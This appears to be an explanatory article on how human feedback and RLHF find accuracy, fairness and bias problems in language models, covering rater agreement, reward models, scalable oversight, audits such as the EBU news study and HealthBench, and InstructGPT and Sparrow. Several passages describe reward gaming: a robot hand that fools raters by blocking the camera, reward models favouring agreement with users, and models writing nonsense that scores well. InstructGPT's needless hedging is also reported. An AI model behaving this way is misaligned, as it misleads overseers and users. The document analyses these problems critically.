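# Human feedback as a way to find accuracy, fairness and bias problems in language models, and its limits on tasks people cannot easily judge

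## What human feedback is and how it reaches a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Human feedback is any judgement by a person on that text, such as a score, a choice between two outputs, a flagged error or a written correction. AI companies pay people called raters to make these judgements, and also collect reactions from users. Developers look through this feedback for faults in the model's text, then train the model further to make those faults rarer. The best-known method for this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

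Using human feedback to fix accuracy, fairness and bias problems assumes that people who read a model's outputs will notice where it gets facts wrong or treats groups of people unequally, and that their judgements can be used to correct the model. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A rater may spot a false date, but the training method may discard that information. Or the training may follow the raters on a point where they were wrong.

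### Forms of feedback

The simplest form of human feedback is a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a five-point scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Even this simple score combines accuracy, clarity and usefulness in one number.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two responses to the same prompt (the user's question or request) is better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave raters six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses. Three to five raters judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The chip company NVIDIA has released the roughly 40,000 comparisons as an open dataset.

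Raters can also mark or correct specific errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that lists the three most common gases in the earth's atmosphere as nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. A rater can mark the sentence about carbon dioxide as untrue, or rewrite the answer to put argon third. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an edited answer and its original form a pair in which the edited answer is the preferred one, so developers can use corrections in the same training as comparisons.

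Users mostly give feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Lambert reproduces one such choice from ChatGPT in which the two answers were so close in content that OpenAI would have learned little from a vote for either.

Numbers, rankings and votes leave out the rater's reasons. A developer can learn what to fix from a written comment such as "Misses the ethical concerns", an example in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *HelpSteer3* that if a rater marks down a response of thousands of words for correctness, nobody can infer from the mark where the mistake is. They therefore had more than 7,000 raters write comments of two to ten sentences, and sent the comments to other people who edited the answers. Early on, some editors ignored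 the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. Those edits tended to shorten the answers, probably because deleting text is less work than writing it.

Projects often combine several forms of feedback. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters scored each answer, ranked the answers, wrote critiques labeled by severity from minor to critical, and in some rounds rewrote the answer to address each critique.

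The form of feedback affects what developers find out. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores people gave answers one at a time with scores people gave the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave inconsistent results on 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of that may be ordinary disagreement between people, but the paper's explanation is that raters attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed more often about each type of flagged error than about which answer was better overall, and that both tasks took about six minutes per question. This supports flagging errors, but their raters had reference passages to check the answers against, which raters of open-ended questions usually lack.

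### Accuracy, fairness and social bias

An output is factually accurate if its statements agree with the facts, or with a source text if the model is working from one. To measure how well raters judge accuracy, researchers need a gold label, which is an answer they treat as correct and compare with the rater's verdict.

A model is fair when it treats people who differ only in their group (such as sex, ethnicity or religion) equally well wherever the group is irrelevant. Social bias is a model's tendency to treat or describe groups of people differently without good reason. Medical advice, for example, may rightly differ between men and women. People disagree about many other cases, so a gold label for fairness is harder to get than one for a fact such as the boiling point of water.

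Bias is also harder to see in a single output. Suppose a model writes warmer job references for men than for women with the same record. Each letter may look fine on its own, and the fault appears only when someone compares many letters. In an ordinary pairwise comparison, raters see two answers to the same prompt, so they will catch an openly demeaning answer much more easily than a difference in how the model answers separate prompts.

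Raters may not see the demeaning answers either. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues filtered out responses containing bias, stereotypes, profanity or illegal content before the rating began. There are good reasons to spare raters such material, but a model that learns only from these comparisons has few examples showing that a stereotype makes an answer worse.

Social bias in a model is distinct from systematic rater error, which is a mistake that many of the people judging the model make in the same direction. Adding raters does not cancel such an error. If each rater errs on three items in ten, independently of the others, the majority vote of nine raters is wrong on only about one item in ten. But if all nine share a misconception, the majority vote will be wrong too. The shared mistake need not concern social groups; raters may, for example, overrate confident prose. When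 most raters hold the same prejudice about a social group, training on their judgements can turn their error into a social bias of the model.

### Rater agreement

Since gold labels are scarce, developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people give the same judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, cites three well-known training projects in which raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time.

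Some of that is luck. Two people who each choose answer A half the time, at random, will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. For graded comparisons, researchers use a weighted kappa, which falls more when two raters strongly prefer opposite answers than when they slightly prefer opposite answers.

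Reported agreement between raters depends heavily on how the data were filtered. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89. Before computing it, they kept only the three judgements per pair that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. They name this filtering as one cause of the high figure. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every rater's judgement from HelpSteer2, an older dataset in the same series, and got 0.389. The datasets differ in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but 0.89 should not be read as the rate at which people agree about answers.

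The filter is a particular problem for accuracy. Wang and colleagues drop pairs with wide disagreement because it can mean that the question is a matter of taste or that some raters missed something important. In the second case, the lone dissenter may be the one who noticed the false statement. When the *HelpSteer3* team inspected early comments, the outliers tended to be mistaken, so the rule is sensible on average. It is least safe on specialist questions, where only one rater in five may know the subject.

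Even unanimous agreement among raters proves little about whether they are right. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at 2,885 comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of them, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners. If one answer was better in those cases, one pair had agreed on the worse one. Agreement shows that raters are applying a similar standard, but that standard may be mistaken.

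### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already follow instructions and answer questions. Developers first have the model write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters choose the best one. Developers ask raters to compare answers rather than write them because most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

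The second step is to fit a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to predict how people would score an output. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last part replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. No rater ever supplied that number. The developers recover it from the choices by means of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. The formula gives each answer a hidden positive strength, and sets A's chance of beating B at A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives

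P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers and 70 prefer A. The formula fits those votes when exp(rA − rB) equals 70/30, so the gap between the rewards is ln(70/30), about 0.85. Training finds this gap by minimising the average penalty over the 100 votes, where the penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to that rater's choice. The average penalty is 0.69 with a gap of 0 and 0.73 with a gap of 2, which overstates the preference for A. It is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is about 0.85.

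The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward has no zero point that separates good answers from bad ones. This matters for accuracy because raters often compare two flawed answers. Lambert points out that both answers may be false, and that the chosen one is only the better of the two.

The gap of 0.85 also does not show what kind of preference produced it. All 100 raters might mildly prefer A, each choosing it seven times out of ten. Or 70 might firmly prefer A while the other 30 firmly prefer B because A contains a joke at their group's expense. Both cases produce the same votes and the same gap. The second case is the one that matters for fairness, but nobody can distinguish it from the first using the reward.

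Comparisons can also lose the strength of a preference, as an example from Casper and colleagues shows. A rater always values type A answers at 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. The rater's valuations of B average 4, yet the rater prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so A gets the higher reward.

In practice, a few raters judge each pair of answers, and developers commonly train on only the majority's choice, which discards the minority's votes. Keeping all the votes does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, and both kinds predicted similar gaps in score between the two answers whether the raters had agreed or disagreed.

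In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges these answers, so raters influence this step only through the reward model, which has to extrapolate from their earlier comparisons. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because without it language models often end up writing nonsense that scores well. They also collect new comparisons from raters after a while, because the language model's answers drift away from the kind the reward model was trained on.

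RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition, describes it as the stage that mainly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For mathematics and other work with checkable answers, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program tests whether the answer is right. Language models also supply many of the judgements that people once made, though outsiders do not know how much the latest models rely on each. Human raters therefore matter less than they did in 2022 for the accuracy of calculations. The need for human judgement of fairness has shrunk much less, because no program can certify that an answer is fair.

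### Correct, approved and rewarded

An output's correctness, a person's approval of it, and its reward model score are separate matters, though much writing about RLHF does not distinguish them. For the earlier answer about the atmosphere, correctness depends on whether carbon dioxide is in fact the third most common gas in the air. A rater's approval depends on what the rater knows and whether they look it up. The reward depends on patterns in earlier approvals, for instance that fluent and well-organised answers usually won.

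Even careful raters can approve of incorrect behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned instead to move between the viewer and the object, and the raters approved because this looked like grasping on the screen.

The reward can also differ from what raters approve of, and from what they would approve of if they knew more. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to raters who could not judge the outputs well. It proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how closely a given rater's choice is likely to match that person's real preferences.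 In a test with unreliable raters, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality.

Developers who check a trained model by asking the same sort of people to judge it again will miss the first kind of gap. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warned that such a check can confirm that the model has fitted the raters' judgements, but not that those judgements capture what matters. If raters approved a type of false answer during training, similar raters will probably approve it in the test.

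Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require an approach other than RLHF. They count hasty or inattentive rating and the choice of unrepresentative raters as tractable. OpenAI reported in 2022 that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. The fundamental problems that Casper and colleagues list include people's inability to evaluate hard tasks well, the ease with which outputs can mislead them, and the use of a single reward function for a society whose members want different things. They say the line between the two kinds is not sharp, and it rests more on argument than on measurement. Still, it suggests that better pay, more time and wider recruitment would reduce the tractable errors, but that more ratings of the same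 kind would not reduce the fundamental ones.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that aim to keep human judgement of AI reliable as tasks become too hard for people to judge unaided. The term first referred to a slightly different problem. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts, Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to make good use of a *limited amount* of human oversight in training. For example, nobody can spend hours inspecting every room a cleaning robot has finished, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as looking for visible dirt, and a robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug will score well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, shifted the emphasis to difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that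 may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, includes both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating the behaviour. These problems need different remedies, because raters who could judge any one of a million simple answers may not be able to judge them all, and extra time may not help them judge a single long proof. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on extending *human* oversight to very large quantities of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research produces, and no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

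## Audits in which experts and the public look for faults

In an audit of a language model, people examine a sample of its outputs and record the faults they find. Because the organisers want a measurement, they can choose auditors for their knowledge. Journalists judge news answers, physicians judge medical advice, and native speakers judge stories set in their own country. Audits should therefore give people their best chance of spotting a model's faults, but the measured error rate still depends heavily on which questions the organisers asked and how strict the auditors were.

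### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked each assistant the same 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to provoke errors. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own articles where possible.

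The 271 journalists who judged the 2,709 answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which meant loaded wording that the cited source had not used. For each criterion they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

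The journalists found a significant issue of some kind in 45% of the answers, and significant inaccuracies, including garbled quotations, in 20%. Poor sourcing was more common, at 31%, and covered both answers that cited nothing and answers whose sources did not support them. Much of it came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two assistants. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant inaccuracies, from 18% to 22%.

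Any informed reader could catch some of the errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Catching other errors required knowing the story or checking the source. Perplexity attributed a quotation about a refuse workers' strike to Birmingham City Council, but the BBC could not find it in the cited article or anywhere else. Gemini wrote that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, but the new law covered selling and supplying them. An ordinary rater comparing two fluent answers could easily miss either of these errors.

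The rate of significant issues varied widely by question, so the overall rate depended on which 30 questions the audit used. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster judged only about 120 answers to the shared questions, so some of that spread is due to chance. But if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all of them would fall between 36% and 54%. Assistants probably do worse in some languages, where they have less material to draw on. Some journalists may also have been stricter. The Dutch broadcaster objected to an answer that mentioned "positive developments" on climate change, because "positive" is a value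 judgement, but many people would have accepted the phrase. Nobody can separate these causes, since each broadcaster's journalists judged only their own set of answers, and the EBU says that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence was clear for every significant issue the journalists had reported. This removes false alarms but does little to catch errors the journalists missed, so by the journalists' own standard the 20% rate for accuracy issues is more likely too low than too high. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their articles. They printed many of the faulty answers, so readers can confirm that the faults are real, but not that the rate is right.

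The BBC had audited the same four assistants on answers from December 2024. Between the two audits, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is too large to be chance, and it came even though the second audit used free versions and the first used mostly paid ones. But the organisers had to fix the second set of questions further in advance, which left out some of the fast-moving stories that assistants handle worst. The share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

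The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe old products. OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT before the audit was published.

More recent audits used different questions, so they cannot show whether the trend continued, but their results are more favourable. The US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, to write queries based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

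For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated information as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A rater in England could easily miss the second fault when the rule was correct for England.

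### Health answers judged against physicians' criteria

For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, physicians wrote down what a good answer to each conversation should contain, and a model, GPT-4.1, checks new answers against their lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to build 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. The criteria include whether an answer directs emergencies to urgent care and whether it asks for information it needs.

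Once physicians have written the criteria, OpenAI can test any number of models against them, but the criteria can only catch faults that somebody anticipated. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that OpenAI produced the conversations partly with AI and partly by having people try to make models fail, and then selected for difficulty. Because these conversations are harder than ordinary ones, a HealthBench score is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT gives its users bad medical advice.

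OpenAI had physicians grade a sample of answers to check whether GPT-4.1 applied the criteria as a physician would. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so chance alone would give about 65% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.36. OpenAI's analysis, which used its own measures, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians in the same range. So the model grades about as well as another physician, which is a modest standard because physicians often disagree.

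A few harsh or careless graders and badly worded criteria explain little of the disagreement among the physicians. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Which criterion the physicians were applying accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, and nearly all the rest depended on the particular case.

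Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause that a test designer could act on. When a conversation left out context or used ambiguous phrasing, the odds of a split more than doubled. The odds did not rise when a conversation involved real medical uncertainty but had nothing missing. Fuller case descriptions should help only a little, because this factor also explains about 3% of the variation.

Physicians rarely disagree about clearly good answers but often disagree about borderline ones. This is partly because the analysis uses the same votes to measure an answer's quality, but a smaller effect remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for that. Physicians' judgements are therefore more reliable for finding clear failures than for ranking two good models.

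OpenAI also tested whether physicians could still improve on the models. It asked physicians to answer HealthBench conversations, some unaided and some with model answers to edit. Physicians' edits improved the model answers from September 2024, while unaided physicians scored lowest of all. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newest models, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored higher than physicians' answers. According to OpenAI's paper on HealthBench, physicians' edits to these newer answers no longer raised the scores.

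The physicians' edits no longer measurably improved the answers' scores, but the answers may still have contained errors that physicians could see. The score is based on how well an answer covers the items on a list, so removing a dangerous sentence may raise it little if no item addresses that danger. OpenAI cautions that physicians do not normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favour the models.

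In the successor test, HealthBench Professional (April 2026), physicians had unlimited time and internet access, and their answers scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models.

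Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians also tried it on 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The same product scored 59 out of 100 on another OpenAI audit. The two audits used different measures and different samples, so anyone who quotes either figure should say which questions it came from.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and access to the internet. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on every criterion. It also recorded fewer failures from GPT-5.5 Instant, such as missing a warning sign or not asking the user a question it should have asked.

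This addresses the concern that GPT-4.1 was grading answers from related models. But OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product and gave no counts of the failures. A panel can also miss an error that most physicians would make, and only tests with known answers can measure how often raters approve something wrong. The result is strong evidence that physicians prefer the newer answers. It also means that physicians are now auditing answers better than their peers could have written, which is when their approval is hardest to interpret.

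### Bias and cultural errors across languages

Because gold labels for bias are scarce, the auditor's own reaction is often the main evidence, and it matters more who the auditors are.

In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Their *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* report (2025) describes how participants from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce stereotypes in English and regional languages. More than 50 people took part in person, many with a background in fields such as linguistics or sociology, and some 300 joined online. Most of the successful attempts were in the regional languages, and the rest were in English.

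The challenge showed that people could still elicit stereotypes in other languages after safety training done largely in English. Because participants were trying to produce stereotypes, the results do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Counting successes also does not show which language is worst, unless people tried equally hard in each. The exercise is better suited to finding stereotypes that tests have missed, since someone from Vietnam or Tamil Nadu can think of prejudices that a test designer in California has never heard of.

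*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, instead covers cultural errors in responses to ordinary requests. These errors need not be insulting or even false. In one story set in Bangladesh, the character goes to a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another response describes an Indonesian city as smelling pleasantly of jasmine, a scent that Indonesian readers associate with funerals. The researchers call such errors *thick*, because noticing them requires a sense of context and connotation, and call plain factual and language mistakes *thin*.

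Three models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers, from a pool of 44, marked and explained the errors in each text. Two model judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately did the same. The native speakers then reviewed what the others had marked, and an error stayed in the dataset only if every person who reviewed it agreed. This left 7,470 errors.

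People and the models tended to find different kinds of errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. But people found fewer errors overall, an average of 2.26 per text. The final dataset has about 7.1 per text, so the models must have supplied many errors that native speakers had missed and then accepted. The speakers may have accepted some of these out of deference, since it is easier to agree with a written explanation than to argue with it. Still, an error found by a model counted only if both native speakers agreed.

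The researchers tested ten models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. On the full dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, catching 55% of the errors. About 46% of the passages it marked matched a recorded error, although some of the others may contain real errors that nobody recorded.

The gap was widest for omissions. The six strongest judges detected between 36% and 72% of explicit language errors, but only 19% to 31% of the cases where a text lacked essential cultural context. When one model, Gemma 4, was given definitions and examples of each kind of error, the share of thick errors it detected rose by 6.8 percentage points, but it also raised more false alarms.

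The researchers adapted an existing fact-checking method that compares each claim in a text with Wikipedia, but its results matched the human annotators' judgments very poorly. One model had written that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automated check of cultural norms accepted this claim because it fits the documented fact that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. The Korean annotators marked it as wrong because no such desserts exist there.

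*JuICE* is also relevant to fairness, because the number of errors depended on the language. Bangladeshi annotators and the model judges together recorded about 11.6 errors per text in Bengali and 5.4 in English. A Bangladeshi who uses these models in Bengali therefore seems to get about twice as many errors as one who uses English. The difference was much smaller for Korean, with 7.4 errors per text against 6.7 in English. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because different people marked the errors.

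The native speakers also missed some errors. Thick errors were 69.7% of what people found in the American texts and 36.1% in the Bengali ones. The researchers suggest that obvious language mistakes in the Bengali texts drew attention away from subtler cultural ones. Because they recruited mainly through universities and an online platform, they warn that the dataset may over-represent what younger, more educated speakers notice. Like the agreement filter in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the rule that every reviewer must agree can discard a lone objection, such as when the only reviewer from a minority objects to a stereotype about that group.

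### Perceived political slant

There is no obvious profession to consult about political bias, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, 10,007 Americans judged whether 24 models' answers to 30 political questions leaned left or right. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents rated the new answers as less slanted.

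These ratings are good evidence of how the answers came across but weaker evidence that they were slanted, because readers judge slant by their own idea of what is neutral. If an answer correctly reports that a popular claim by one party is false, that party's supporters may see it as biased. If the facts on a list of questions happen to favour the other side, an accurate model will look partisan. Ratings can also miss bias. An answer that gives equal space to a true claim and a false one may strike most people as balanced, and a slant that nearly everyone in the country shares will not show up in the ratings.

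Westwood, Grimmer and Hall argue that no agreed standard of neutrality exists, and they do not claim to have measured slant against an objective one. They also argue that perceptions matter in themselves because they partly determine whether people trust and use a model. The simplest objection, that raters are just complaining about hearing the other side, does not explain why Democrats would find an answer too left-leaning. Their ratings make it likelier that some answers had a real tilt in tone or emphasis, but do not show which ones.

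Training a model until people perceive it as neutral is an improvement if the fault lies in its tone. But if respondents were reacting to facts they disliked, the same training would make the model less accurate even as its ratings improved. It would be safer to check the disputed answers for accuracy before training on the ratings.

US procurement policy now relies on user reports of this kind. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies how to buy language models that meet two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain from the vendor a way for end users to give feedback on outputs that violate the principles. Such a report shows that a user perceived a slant, but the agency still has to work out whether the output was partisan or the user just didn't like it.

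### Faults that auditors miss

An audit that documents a fault shows that the fault exists and roughly how often it occurs in answers to the questions asked. A clean result is harder to interpret, partly because an audit can miss a rare fault by chance. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of answers, the chance that n answers contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An audit as large as the EBU's, with 2,709 answers, has a 76% chance of containing no example of a fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If each received a single answer, about 23,000 people a week would get one with that fault.

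Auditors need larger samples to find rare faults, but a larger sample does not help if they cannot recognise the fault. In *JuICE*, for example, native speakers acknowledged some errors only after a model had marked them. In such cases, it is useful to add a different kind of auditor, human or machine.

Reading answers one at a time also hides inconsistencies between them. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT, and the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity, whether Trump was starting a trade war. Both answers were yes, but ChatGPT's named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's named the European Union. A Canadian and a Belgian journalist might each find their own answer reasonable, and the EBU noticed the pattern only by comparing the two. Because the answers came from different assistants, many more pairs would be needed to show that the user's country caused the difference.

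Full Fact could see inconsistency because it asked the same chatbot the same question day after day. To detect a social bias like the one in the earlier job reference example, auditors need a similar design in which they send the same request many times and change only the person's name, sex or dialect.

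## Training experiments and what feedback corrected or left in place

An audit can show that a model has a fault, but not whether human feedback would remove it. To test this, researchers compare the model's outputs before and after developers train it on the feedback. These comparisons show that feedback clearly reduces errors a rater could check, but reduces social bias much less.

### InstructGPT

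The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted harmful text in a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

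Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A separate group of contractors, who had not supplied training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own raters. But both groups came from the same hiring platforms, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

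The clearest gain in accuracy was on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from a text in the prompt and raters could check it against that text. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. The gain was less clear on TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that many people answer wrongly. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but they call the improvement small in their results. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

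Feedback may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the prompt. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This partly reflects OpenAI's instructions to raters, who prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

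On social bias, Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement. They used two sets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, in which the sentences of a pair differ in a way that can reveal a bias, such as a pronoun. If p is the model's probability for one sentence as a share of the total for the pair, the score is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split of probability between the two sentences scores the maximum of 1 bit and counts as unbiased, while an 80–20 split scores 0.72. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, and lower when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues note that the trained models seemed more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs were stereotypical, so the lower scores are only weak evidence that bias grew. The results give no sign that it shrank.

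The raters also judged whether each output denigrated a protected class. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, too few outputs did so to show any difference between the models.

### Sparrow

DeepMind asked raters narrower questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow that could search Google and show raters the evidence for its answers. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Some raters chose the best of several replies. Others tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had.

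Narrower questions made the judgements more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.53 when they were asked about specific rules and 0.37 when they were asked whether a conversation was harmful in general. An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these attempts, about a third of the rate for the chatbot it started from. Raters judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence, compared with 61% to 71% for versions without the training. These figures don't measure how often the answers were true, because an answer can be well supported by a bad source.

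The training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They collected less data on these rules in order to protect raters from distressing material, a trade-off that also affects *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Sparrow's searches sometimes turned up web pages that supported a stereotype. And many of the people choosing the best reply had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them.

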